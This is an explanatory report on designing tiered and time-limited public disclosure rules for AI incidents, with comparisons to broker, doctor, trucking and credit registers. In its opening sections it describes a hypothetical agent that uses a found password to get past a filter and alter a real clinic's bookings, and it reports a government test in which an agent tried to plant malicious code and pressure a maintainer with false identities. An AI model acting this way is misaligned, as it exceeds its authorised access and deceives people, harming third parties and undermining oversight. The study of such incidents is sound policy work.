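# Tiered and time-limited public disclosure of AI safety incidents

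## What does a disclosure rule decide?

A disclosure rule for AI incidents determines what people outside a company may learn after an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it. Under a tiered rule, how much the public sees depends on how serious the event was. Under a time-limited rule, it also depends on the date, because a record may be published late, removed after some years, or both. Public registers and accident investigators already apply similar rules to their records, and lawmakers have begun to require reports of AI incidents.

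In an invented case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks without a person approving each step. Its task is to repair a fault in a copy of a clinic's booking software. The agent finds a working password in an old file, gets past the filter that should have kept it off the internet, logs in to the real clinic's system and moves 212 appointments. Nine hours later an engineer notices, stops the agent and writes a report. The report contains her name, her admission that she had left the filter half configured, the names of the clinic and the patients, a log of every step the agent took to get past the filter, and two pages on how the developer's monitoring software works.

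Whoever writes the rule has to settle five things about this report:

1. Who must hear of it: a government authority, the clinic, the patients, the public, or only some of these.
2. Which parts each of them sees. The clinic needs the log to find out what the agent touched. A newspaper reader doesn't.
3. When they see it. After two days nobody may know the cause, and the agent's way in may still be open.
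4. For how long the public can go on seeing it.
5. Who may change any of these answers later, and on what grounds.

The last item is easy to leave out of a draft, but it matters because early accounts of a complicated failure tend to lack detail. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They suggest that for severe AI incidents, a law could require a quick first report and let the developer amend it as the investigation continues. If the facts in a report change, its classification may have to change too.

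### Always, conditionally and never public

An always-public record is one that anyone may see and that nobody ever takes down. A conditionally public record is public only while it meets a stated condition. For example, it may be public only if the harm was serious, only after the clinic has changed its passwords, or only for as long as the developer sells the product. A never-public record is one that an authority holds but may not release to the public. A rule can also split a single report, putting its summary in one category and its log in another.

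Disclosure rules involve time in three ways, which people often confuse. Delayed release means withholding a record at first and publishing it after a set time or event. Expiry means removing a record from public view after a set time or event, whether or not the authority keeps it. Retention is how long the holder must keep the record, regardless of who may see it. A developer may therefore have to store the full file after the public web page expires, or be free to delete its logs while the public summary stays up.

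Retaining evidence can be a heavy duty, even though it makes none of that evidence public. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices call for developers to preserve the model, its intermediate versions, its reasoning traces and even the actions that a safeguard rejected. The article, written by lawyers, advises companies to reconcile this with their existing retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident happens.

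One record can pass through all three categories. Suppose the rule for the clinic case uses severity tiers, which are grades of seriousness that determine how a developer reports an event and what the authority publishes.

| Time | What happens | Category of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | The developer files its report. Nobody has found an injury, so the authority picks the lowest severity tier, whose reports it may not release. | Never public |
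| Day 40 | The clinic discovers that one patient missed an urgent scan. The authority moves the report up a tier, where release waits until the affected clinic is secure. | Conditionally public, not yet visible |
| Day 75 | The clinic finishes replacing its login system. The authority publishes a summary for five years. | Conditionally public, visible |
| Year 3 | A second developer repeats the mistake. The authority uses a power to make important summaries permanent. | Always public |
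| Year 10 | The duty to keep the full file ends, and the developer deletes its logs. | Always public |

The wait from day 40 to day 75 is delayed release. Without the decision in year 3, the summary would have expired soon after year 5, while the developer would still have had to keep the file for almost five more years. "Never" is weaker than it looks because it describes only what the authority may do with the record in its current tier. The record can change tiers, as it did on day 40, but only if someone has the power to move it.

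### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An event is recorded only after somebody decides that the rule covers it, so what gets recorded depends heavily on the rule's definitions. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident although nothing has happened yet. The half-configured filter was a hazard on the day before the test. If a colleague had happened to unplug the machine just before the agent got through, the run would have been a near miss.

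Published definitions differ from this one and from each other. Wei and Heim count both near misses and events that did harm as incidents, and use "hazard" only for conditions or capabilities in a system. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that was only potentially harmful, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The trade body techUK quotes the OECD's definition of a more serious hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster".

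Security law is looser again. The US statute that CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* reproduce includes an imminent threat to an information system, and even a violation of an acceptable-use policy, with no harm needed. The October practices go the same way for AI agents. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. (The agencies' own term is "SI control incident": as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.)

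These definitions give the same real event different labels. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, set agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safeguards off. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The attempt is a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. Under the October wording it looks like a control incident, if the action was "significant". Whether a law requiring publication of every "AI incident" would cover the attempt depends on which definition the drafters had copied.

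The lower limit of "near miss" is just as awkward to define. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the standards for a public collection of reported AI harms, counts an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the movement and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard contained the event. The October definition depends on whether there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so an agent that its own safeguard stopped might well qualify.

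The cause of an incident also matters, because the word "uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do. If a hostile message hidden in the old file had directed the agent to log in to the clinic, the National Law Review account implies that this would not be a control incident, even though the effect on the clinic would have been the same. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, instead put attacks on AI systems in one category and harm from misuse or malfunction in another. NIST is still working on this, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for guidance on attacks but only a "possible" second part on misuse and malfunction.

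The reporting threshold is the least serious event that a rule requires a company to report. If AI resembles medicine, a threshold set at actual harm would leave out most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. They also describe a gap in some US states' breach-reporting laws, which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the gap to stay silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. States that closed it saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 percent.

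Above the threshold, the severity tier applies. The OECD lists possible grading factors: the type of harm, the number of people and the area affected, whether the harm can be reversed, and whether it could recur. The clinic can move 212 appointments back in an afternoon, but the missed scan is harder to put right. A grade based only on the number of people affected would not reflect that difference.

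### The authority, the affected party and the public

A developer can disclose an incident to an authority, to an affected party, or to the public, and each disclosure serves a different purpose. Reporting to an authority lets officials decide whether to step in. Notifying an affected party, meaning a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the incident touched, lets that party limit the damage. Publishing lets the public judge the incident.

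Wei and Heim distinguish reporting, a formal message from one party up to one authority, from disclosure, which goes from one party to many. Their "disclosure" covers both affected parties and the public. These two groups are better treated separately, because an affected clinic needs details within hours, while the public can usually be told less, and later. The October practices do treat them separately. They say developers should notify anyone whose system an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and give those parties' response teams timelines and transcripts. Developers should also meet their legal duties to report to government, then volunteer further information on control incidents and near misses. For the public, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the advice as sharing details where appropriate and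 "as early as feasible", which sets no deadline.

Affected parties may still feel overlooked. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, while the outsiders the agents reached were doing neither. Mitiga sells security products, but he is right about the intended readers.

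Developers can also share reports among themselves. Wei and Heim treat this as a separate activity, with information moving in several directions between trusted parties. A report that circulates only in such a group does not count as a never-public record, because no authority holds it. Authorities also cannot count on hearing from the people harmed. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, and 10 percent told a government agency.

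### The interests in conflict

Patients and other clinics have an interest in being warned and having a choice. If a clinic about to buy a similar agent knows what happened with the first one, it can ask harder questions or wait. To do that, it needs to know the product's name before it signs the contract.

Other developers mostly want to know the cause. If a half-configured filter let the agent out, every company with a similar test setup can check its own filter, and it hardly matters to them whose filter failed. Developers can learn the same lesson from near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in healthcare, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

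Deterrence depends on somebody knowing which company had the incident. A company that expects regulators or customers to read about its failures has a reason to spend money on preventing them. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to US state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. This incentive may explain the reduction, but the figure concerns reports to an authority and does not isolate the effect of publicity.

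Disclosure rules can also affect how candid people are in their reports. The engineer might have left out her admission about the filter if she had expected a lawyer to read it aloud. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded those reports from use in court. Wei and Heim add that firms that fear litigation may keep fewer records.

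Disclosure can affect the privacy of people who had no part in the decision to run the test. A list of the 212 patients would show their neighbours and employers that they attend the clinic. De-identification, which means removing details that would identify who reported an event or was involved in it, helps both the patients and the engineer, but in a small town the phrase "a local clinic" may still reveal most of this information.

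The developer will say that the two pages on monitoring software are a trade secret, because it paid to work out those methods and a rival could copy them for free. But those may be the pages another developer most needs to understand why nobody noticed for nine hours.

Finally, anyone who reads the log learns how to get an agent past that filter, including people who want to do so. With ordinary software, an authority can withhold the details until the maker has fixed the flaw. But Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, so there may be no specific date when the details become safe to publish.

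## How do public registers sort records and take them down?

Regulators in the United States have had to settle most of these questions for records about people and companies. Investors can look up a broker, patients can look up a doctor, and a federal agency scores trucking companies on the results of roadside inspections. All three systems treat old or minor records more lightly than recent or serious ones, but their rules define "old" and "serious" quite differently. For brokers and doctors, the rule-makers first set short disclosure periods and later lengthened many of them.

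### BrokerCheck

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Since 1988 it has run a public register, now called BrokerCheck, to help investors choose whom to trust with their money. BrokerCheck draws on a larger database of forms that firms and regulators file when a broker registers, leaves a firm or faces discipline. FINRA keeps the forms even after the items drawn from them expire from BrokerCheck.

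Rule 8312, which FINRA last amended in June 2024, determines what goes on BrokerCheck. For a broker who works at a member firm, FINRA releases almost everything on the latest forms, including past jobs, customer complaints and regulators' actions. It also releases any comment from the broker and the exams the broker passed, but not scores or failed exams. This full report stays up for ten years after the broker leaves the industry. After that, FINRA releases a report only if the broker's file contains an event from a short list, and the report covers only that event and the broker's career history.

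| Record | Category | Condition | How long the public can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own record | Always public | None | No limit, even after the firm stops being a member |
| A broker's jobs, registrations and exam passes | Conditionally public | The broker works for a member firm or left within the past ten years | Ten years after leaving, or no limit if the file contains a permanent item |
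| Customer complaint that never led to an award or judgment | Conditionally public | Same | Ten years after leaving |
| Final action by a regulator | Always public | Somebody reported it on a registration form | No limit |
| Criminal conviction or guilty plea | Always public | The broker was on the register on or after 16 August 1999 | No limit |
| Investment-related injunction or civil court finding | Always public | Same | No limit |
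| Award or judgment in a customer's case over sales practices | Always public | Same | No limit |
| Complaint, charge or similar event that a firm reports when a broker leaves | Conditionally public | Three business days have passed | Depends on the event |
| The firm's internal review and its reason for ending the job | Never public | None | Never |
| Case that a regulator withdrew or vacated | Never public | None | Not after the withdrawal |
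| Social Security number, past home addresses, information meant only for regulators | Never public | None | Never |

FINRA can take down an "always public" item that somebody reported in error, and a court can order FINRA to expunge one. A regulator's decision counts as "final" even while the broker is appealing it.

The three-day wait is a minor example of delayed release. It ends early if the event also appears on the form a firm files to register a broker or update the broker's record. In 2009 the rule withheld for fifteen days everything on the form filed when a broker leaves a firm.

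Until November 2009, BrokerCheck records expired much sooner, two years after a person left the industry. An investor who looked up a broker three years after a regulator had expelled them for fraud would have found nothing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-66* (2009) made the disclosure of final regulatory actions permanent from 30 November that year. FINRA reasoned that former brokers may move to other investment-related work or "attain other positions of trust", where the public might want to know about their past. The change did not extend to complaints, arbitration claims or criminal records.

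A year later, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-34* (2010) extended the two-year period to ten years, effective 6 November 2010, and added convictions, injunctions and customers' awards to the permanent list.

The same notice changed the treatment of old complaints. If a complaint is more than two years old and nobody has settled or decided it, it drops off the current forms. So does one that the firm settled for less than $15,000 ($10,000 before May 2009). FINRA calls these Historic Complaints. Until 23 August 2010, BrokerCheck showed them only if all of the following were true:

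- The complaint had become historic on or after 19 March 2007.
- The newest complaint or customer case on the broker's file was less than ten years old.
- The broker had at least three items on file altogether, counting complaints, customer cases and regulatory actions.

The last condition amounted to a three-strikes rule. An investor could not see one or two old complaints, and might reasonably have assumed the broker's record was clean. FINRA abolished all three conditions, and BrokerCheck now includes any complaint that became historic on or after 16 August 1999, around when the underlying database moved to the web.

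### One broker over twenty years

Suppose a broker, Paul Keane, joins a firm in year 0, having passed his qualifying exam after failing it once. BrokerCheck shows the pass but not the earlier failure. In year 2 a customer complains that he put her savings into something far too risky. The firm rejects the complaint and she takes it no further. By year 5 the complaint is a Historic Complaint, and anyone can still read it under the current rule.

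In year 6 a second customer accepts $40,000 to drop a claim. In year 8 a third alleges that Keane misled him when selling him a fund and wins $9,000 in arbitration. Keane leaves the industry in year 9. His firm tells FINRA why it let him go and what its internal review found, but the public never sees either. Everything else stays on BrokerCheck for ten more years.

In year 19 the complaint and the $40,000 settlement disappear from Keane's BrokerCheck record. The $9,000 award stays, along with his employment history, because awards are on the permanent list and settlements aren't. If the third customer had also settled, for any amount, BrokerCheck would no longer show anything about him.

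Then in year 20 he joins another firm. He is a current broker again, so the fuller list applies to him and FINRA once more shows the complaint and the settlement. Expiry under Rule 8312 can therefore be reversed, as long as FINRA keeps the records it no longer shows.

Under the conditions that FINRA abolished in 2010, ignoring their start date, the first complaint would have disappeared from public view once it became historic. It would have reappeared in year 8, when the award became Keane's third item. Under the two-year limit, the whole file would have disappeared in year 11.

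### The Medical Board of California

The Medical Board of California, which licenses the state's doctors, discloses records under two sections of the California Business and Professions Code. *Section 2027* (2020) lists what the Board must post on its website. These website rules date from January 2015. Section 803.1, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists what the Board must tell anyone who asks. A record can therefore be removed from the website and still be available on request.

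| Record | Category | Condition | How long it stays on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or surrender of the licence, final suspension, probation | Always public | The surrender followed disciplinary proceedings or an investigation | No limit |
| Felony conviction | Always public | The Board has a record of it | No limit |
| Malpractice judgment or arbitration award | Always public | No court reversed the judgment on appeal | No limit |
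| Hospital's decision to end a doctor's right to practise there | Conditionally public | A medical disciplinary reason | No limit, or ten years after the hospital restores the right |
| Public letter of reprimand | Conditionally public | None beyond its age | Ten years |
| Malpractice settlements of $30,000 or more | Conditionally public | At least three in five years, or four in a high-risk specialty | Five years |
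| Citation (a minor sanction, usually a fine) that the doctor has resolved | Conditionally public | The doctor paid or complied | Three years |
| Formal accusation, restraining order, interim suspension | Conditionally public | Still pending or in force | Until it ends |
| Hospital's report, and the report of a malpractice judgment | Never public | None | Never |

In the last row, part of a record is public and part is withheld. The Medical Board of California can say that a hospital ended a doctor's privileges or that a patient won a judgment. The Board's *Public Document List* explains that the law forbids it to release the report behind either statement. For a judgment, the Board refers people to the court. The Board also may not disclose the amount of a settlement. On request, it says only whether the amount was below average, average or above average for the specialty.

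If a court expunges a doctor's conviction, the conviction stays on the page. The Board has six months to post a notice of the expungement next to it.

Public access to a record after it leaves the website varies a lot. According to *Public Documents*, a 2019 presentation by staff of the Medical Board of California, a public reprimand comes off the doctor's profile after ten years, but the Board will supply it to anyone who asks, with no time limit. A resolved citation stops being public altogether after three years. The Board removes an accusation from the profile at once if it is withdrawn or dismissed. It supplies a withdrawn accusation on request for one more year and a dismissed one indefinitely, so a doctor who fought the charge and won has a longer-lasting public record than one whose charge the Board dropped.

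In 2004 an independent monitor criticised California's disclosure laws as complex and overlapping, and found that together they had created four categories of information about doctors: information the Board had to post, information it had to disclose on request but could not post, information that was legally public but that it did not disclose, and information that was not public (Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, *Bill Analysis*, 2014).

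### Six thousand nine hundred records

The main limit in the website rules used to be a California requirement, in force from 2003, that the Board take down most disciplinary records after ten years. The Center for Health Journalism's *Under new law, medical board reveals some doctor discipline, hides rest* (2014) attributes the limit to lobbying by the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The first removals came on 1 January 2013, when the Board took down about 6,900 records. It then removed 30 to 40 a month.

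The records were still public, and anyone could get them by phoning or visiting the Board's office. But according to the California Assembly's *Bill Analysis* (2014), people would reasonably assume that the website showed everything, and would wrongly conclude that some doctors had no record of discipline. The Board's disclaimers had apparently not solved this. A patient who sees no discipline on a doctor's page has no particular reason to call to ask whether the page is complete.

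Statistical evidence also counted against the limit. In 2008 the California Research Bureau, a unit of the state library, studied accusations against doctors and found that past discipline was the largest single predictor of a new accusation. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development quotes the bureau as calling ten years "a minimum period" for which disciplinary documents were likely to be informative.

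The Board sponsored AB 1886, a bill to drop the limit. The medical association objected that posting everything forever would be punitive, especially for minor matters. After negotiations, the two sides agreed that records of revocations, surrenders and probation would stay online permanently. In exchange, letters of reprimand kept their ten-year limit, while the limit for settlements fell from ten years to five and the limit for citations fell to three. The association then took a neutral position. The governor approved the bill on 25 August 2014, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2014). The Board had promised to restore qualifying records to its site.

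AB 1886 replaced a single disclosure period for almost everything with several that depend on how serious the sanction was, and some of these are shorter than before. The Center for Health Journalism predicted that doctors and their lawyers would bargain harder for the outcomes that expire. It also claimed that disclosure had already discouraged hospitals from reviewing their own doctors and reporting the results. It gives no figures for either claim, but the incentive to bargain is clear, because a doctor who gets probation reduced to a letter of reprimand has a ten-year entry instead of a permanent one.

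### Scores for trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) counts a violation towards a truck or bus company's score for a limited time. The scores are part of its Safety Measurement System (SMS), which helps the agency decide which companies need its attention. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* lists seven scoring categories: unsafe driving, crashes, drivers' working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness.

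An inspector records a violation at the roadside, and it affects the score from the next update, at most about a month later, without a ruling from a court or panel. FreightWaves' *13,273 Trucks Got Parked During Blitz Week* (2026) describes a two-year scoring window, after which the violation no longer counts. The article also shows how little the public depends on official scores. It names the companies with the best and worst results from one week of inspections in May 2026, including one whose trucks inspectors ordered off the road in 17 of 24 inspections.

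Violations also differ in weight. The existing scale runs from 1 to 10, according to the insurance broker Cottingham & Butler. Under a replacement that FMCSA has approved, a violation that puts a vehicle out of service or disqualifies its driver will count 2, and any other violation will count 1. Several violations of the same type in one inspection will count as a single violation.

Suppose an inspector orders a truck off the road for failing brakes and also finds two dead lights and no fire extinguisher. Under the new weights, the brakes count 2, the lights together count 1 and the missing extinguisher counts 1, for a total of 4. Under the old scale, each of the four findings would have had a weight between 1 and 10, so the new scale gives up detail. The total of 4 isn't the company's score, because FMCSA also compares companies with each other.

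FMCSA proposed this in February 2023. The Federal Register (2024) notice lists simpler severity weights and a greater focus on recent violations among the changes. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still treated the overhaul as pending, and reported that it would reduce 973 kinds of violation to 116. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June, keeps the old name for the scoring categories, so the new system had apparently not replaced the old one by then. FMCSA has millions of roadside findings to learn from, and it has decided that two grades of severity are more useful than ten. Designers of severity tiers for AI incidents have far fewer cases to go on, so they should probably not start with ten either.

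### Correcting an entry

A register that publishes mistakes can ruin someone, so all three systems let the subject object. They differ in who decides.

At FINRA, a broker sends in a form with evidence that a fact is wrong. FINRA normally marks the item as disputed, leaves it up, and asks whoever reported it. If that firm or regulator confirms the item, it stays. If the firm has since closed and nobody can check, the item also stays. The broker can't appeal FINRA's decision, though a court or arbitrator may still hear a separate case. (What happens when brokers use those cases to erase complaints is a question for the evidence on expiry.)

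California's Board sends doctors the text of a disclosure under section 803.1 and gives them ten working days to propose corrections, but it may publish before then.

Trucking companies have the most elaborate procedure for challenging a record. The Trucker's *FMCSA* article reports that by October 2026 every state had adopted a three-stage review, with deadlines of 21, 21 and 45 days. The officer who wrote the violation can no longer reject the company's challenge alone, and people who took no part in the first decision must carry out the second review. States must consider challenges for three years after an inspection. That is a year longer than the two-year scoring window FreightWaves reports, so a company may win a correction after the violation has stopped counting toward its score. FMCSA's announcement gave no national figures on whether the reform has led to more corrections.

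### What the rules sort by

Whether there has been a finding matters most in the registers for brokers and doctors. BrokerCheck keeps a regulator's final action forever and never shows one that the regulator withdrew. California posts an accusation while it is pending, then either removes it or makes it part of a permanent disciplinary record. This protects people from unproven charges, but findings take time. The Center for Public Interest Law, which supported AB 1886, told the Senate committee that the Medical Board took an average of 2.36 years to complete an investigation and take public disciplinary action. Requiring a finding before showing anything would have kept patients uninformed for that long.

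Relying on findings also leaves out cases that end in a settlement. The record of Keane's $40,000 settlement expired and the record of his $9,000 award didn't, although the larger sum is probably the better indication of the harm. This could be a serious weakness for AI incidents, because there may be no tribunal to make a finding.

Gravity, the seriousness of the event, is harder to measure than finality, and most of these rules don't measure the harm directly. California goes mainly by the sanction, so the same surgical error could produce a permanent entry or a three-year one, depending on what the Board did about it. For lawsuits that settle, both registers use money, with cut-offs of $15,000 at FINRA and $30,000 in California. Money is a poor guide, and California partly acknowledges this by requiring the Board to state, when it discloses settlements, that some studies found no significant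 correlation between a doctor's malpractice history and competence. Yet the California Research Bureau found that malpractice payouts did have predictive power. Both could be true, since the bureau was predicting accusations and the statement concerns competence, but a patient couldn't tell that from the page.

FMCSA comes closest to grading the danger itself, since any truck an inspector orders off the road could hurt someone that day. It can do this because inspectors check for a known list of faults.

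A register that discloses only repeated events can leave out a single ambiguous one and still show a pattern, but it can also hide the pattern once old events stop counting. For example, a doctor in a low-risk specialty might settle claims of over $30,000 each in March 2020, June 2022 and February 2025. The third settlement makes three within five years, so the website shows them all. About a month later, the first settlement passes the five-year limit, which leaves only two within the period, and the website removes all three. Someone who knows to ask the Board can still learn of the pattern until March 2030, because section 803.1 counts settlements over ten years. FINRA's old three-strikes rule had a related flaw, because it gave the third customer no warning of the first two customers' complaints.

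The remaining criterion is whether the subject is still active. A suspension matters to patients while it is in force. BrokerCheck's ten years start only when a broker leaves, so nothing on the broker's record expires during a forty-year career. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect future customers, but FINRA pointed out in 2009 that a former broker may move to another position of trust.

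Companies fit this criterion less well than people do. Rule 8312 puts no time limit on a firm's record, even after the firm has left the industry. A trucking company's violations, by contrast, stop counting after two years even if it is still operating. BrokerCheck gives investors a firm's history, while FMCSA needs a current estimate of risk. An AI incident register might have to do both, in which case a record could stop counting towards a developer's score long before the register removed it from its website.

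## What happens when old records leave public view?

The California Research Bureau found that past discipline predicts new accusations against doctors, which is a reason to keep old records public. But a time limit also changes how people behave, both before and after they do something wrong. Most research on this uses credit reports. US law requires credit bureaus, the companies that collect and sell borrowers' repayment histories, to drop a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad marks after seven, so economists can study what happens to borrowers when a mark disappears.

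Congress debated these limits in 1969 and 1970. Supporters argued that a person with a permanent mark would never get a fresh start, and also mentioned that computers had limited room for old files. Opponents replied that a mark that disappears is a weaker penalty, and that honest borrowers would end up paying for dishonest ones. Economists later modeled both the fresh-start argument and the opponents' objections.

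### Why forgetting could improve behaviour

*Credit Bureau Policy and Sustainable Reputation Effects in Credit Markets* (Vercammen, 1995) argues that limiting how much credit history lenders see can keep borrowers with good records careful. A new borrower takes care partly to convince lenders that she is a safe risk. After fifteen years of payments, one more hardly affects their opinion, so this reason for care fades. If lenders can see only part of her history, they stay unsure about her, and she still has a reason to take care.

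A limited record can also produce cycles of good and bad conduct. Liu and Skrzypacz (2013), as summarised by Elul and Gottardi (2014) in *Bankruptcy*, study a long-lived player whose public history covers only a fixed number of past periods. Suppose customers of a repair firm can see its last three years. The firm has a reason to do good work until it has three clean years. Its record can't improve after that, so it cuts corners for profit, cheating customers who saw a perfect record, and then starts building a clean record again.

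Elul and Gottardi's model is about borrowers who have already failed. Safe borrowers' projects always succeed, while risky borrowers' projects can fail even when they work hard, and fail more often when they don't. Lenders can't see which type a borrower is or whether she is working hard. A failure on file therefore shows that she is risky, and in the model nobody lends to her again, even if her debt is cancelled. If the failure is removed from her file, she can borrow at the same interest rate as everyone else with a clean file, which leaves her enough of the profit to make hard work worthwhile.

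Their figures, scaled up to a $1,000 loan, give a simple example. A risky borrower's project pays $3,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Working hard costs her $150 and raises her chance of success from 33.3 to 43 percent. For this to be worth it, success has to leave her about $1,552 better off than failure ($150 divided by 0.0967). Suppose also that 30 percent of people with clean files are safe, and that a clean file is worth $500 to her in future loans. She works hard if

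$1,552 ≤ what she keeps from the project + (1 − *q*) × $500,

where *q* is the chance that the bureau forgets a failure.

| Her file | Repayment lenders need if she works hard | What she keeps | Expected loss of future credit if she fails | Gain from succeeding | Does she work hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an old failure | $2,326 | $674 | $0 | $674 | No, so nobody lends |
| Clean, and the bureau never forgets | $1,664 | $1,336 | $500 | $1,836 | Yes |
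| Clean, and the bureau forgets half of failures | $1,664 | $1,336 | $250 | $1,586 | Yes |
| Clean, and the bureau forgets four in five | $1,664 | $1,336 | $100 | $1,436 | No |

Forgetting half of failures gives half of those who fail a second chance, and people with clean files still work hard. Forgetting more than about 57 percent makes the penalty for failure too weak, and they stop working hard. The example leaves out that forgetting also adds risky borrowers to those with clean files, which raises the interest rate for all of them.

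In the full model, with the same project and only 5 percent of new borrowers safe, Elul and Gottardi find that the best policy is to erase a randomly chosen 63.5 percent of failures from the record. Real credit bureaus instead erase failures after a delay, which has a similar effect on incentives. At the model's discount rate, erasing 63.5 percent corresponds to a delay of roughly nine periods.

Whether forgetting helps depends heavily on why people fail. It would never help if hard work guaranteed success, because every failure would then prove slacking. If hard work is so burdensome that no one bothers, the best policy is to forget nothing. Elul and Gottardi also conclude that lenders would never choose to ignore an old default, so regulation has to require forgetting.

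### When does an old record stop predicting anything?

More than 80 percent of US employers check applicants' criminal records, and many of the records they find are old. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, the criminologists Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) used data to try to determine when such a record stops being useful to an employer.

They use the hazard rate, which is the chance that somebody who has stayed out of trouble so far will be arrested in the next period. If 1,000 people are still clean after five years and police arrest 40 of them in the sixth, the hazard rate for that year is 4 percent. The people arrested then leave the calculation, so the next year's rate covers only the other 960. The rate falls the longer people stay clean. The rule is to find the date when it reaches the rate for a comparison group:

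*T* = the smallest *t* for which *h*(*t*) ≤ *g*(*a* + *t*)

Here *a* is the person's age at first arrest, *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate after *t* years without another arrest for people arrested at that age for that offence, and *g* is the arrest rate for everyone who is now the person's age. At *T*, the person is no more likely to be arrested than anyone else of that age.

The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) estimates waiting times from data on about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For those arrested at 18, the waiting time without another arrest was 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 for aggravated assault and 3.8 for burglary. For robbery, it fell from 8.5 years for people first arrested at 16 to 4.4 for those first arrested at 20.

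The choice of comparison group matters as much as the data. "Everyone of that age" includes people with criminal records, which makes the test easier to pass. The hazard rate approaches that of people who have never been arrested but stays slightly higher, so the employer has to decide how much extra risk to accept. The rule then becomes *h*(*t*) ≤ *n*(*a* + *t*) + *δ*, where *n* is the rate for people with no arrests and *δ* is the accepted extra risk. Data can't determine *δ*, and a nursery and a building site could reasonably choose different values.

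The method also addresses only prediction. It doesn't account for whether an 18-year-old would be more willing to commit a robbery knowing that the record would disappear at 25, which is the drawback of forgetting in Elul and Gottardi's model. And the waiting times apply only to people who haven't reoffended, whereas a fixed limit such as the one for bankruptcies removes the record regardless of later behavior.

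### Ten years after a bankruptcy

*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) studied the effect of removing a bankruptcy from a US credit report. Musto had the reports of 44,353 people who had been through the most common form of personal bankruptcy and 20,000 who hadn't. The law sets the removal date years in advance, so a jump in someone's credit score then probably isn't due to a new job or a recovery from illness. Musto compared people in their tenth year after bankruptcy with people in other years to allow for the ordinary effect of another year passing.

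Removing the bankruptcy records helped people whose files were otherwise good. Former bankrupts who had ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of credit scores moved up by about 19 percentile points, and credit card limits for the better-scoring filers rose by about $1,800. But fewer than 4 percent of the filers in the comparison ranked that high. People with the worst scores gained almost nothing, because lenders could still see many other reasons to refuse them.

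The gains in credit scores didn't last. Musto followed 2,888 people whose bankruptcies had come off their credit files by April 1996. In that month their scores were about 6 points higher than their old scores predicted, but by September 1997 they were about 8 points lower. These people also owed about $8,200 more than predicted and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto calls the removal "market efficiency in reverse" because lenders had lost information they needed and lent too much.

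The later results are weaker evidence than the initial jump. Musto compared former bankrupts with people who had started with the same scores but had never been bankrupt, rather than with bankrupts whose records were still visible, so some of the decline might have happened even if the records had stayed visible. A second set of reports, with monthly data, shows the same reversal, but only 96 people in it had a bankruptcy record removed, and by 24 months the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether their scores were still lower.

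Elul and Gottardi accept Musto's findings but reject his conclusion. Their model also predicts that people whose defaults are removed from their records will borrow more and default more often than others with the same score. In the model, removal can still be good policy because some of that borrowing pays for worthwhile projects. Musto's data can't settle the disagreement because they include debts and late payments but not what people did with the money. Musto also points out that people might borrow carefully for years to be ready for the removal date, or might file for bankruptcy more readily because they expect the record to be removed, but he didn't test either possibility.

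### Who pays for other people's clean files?

Sweden shortened the period for which credit bureaus could report defaults. According to Elul and Gottardi, Bos and Nakamura (2013) found that lenders became stricter with people who had poor credit histories, and more borrowers defaulted, but total lending rose. Bos and Nakamura thought the change was worthwhile.

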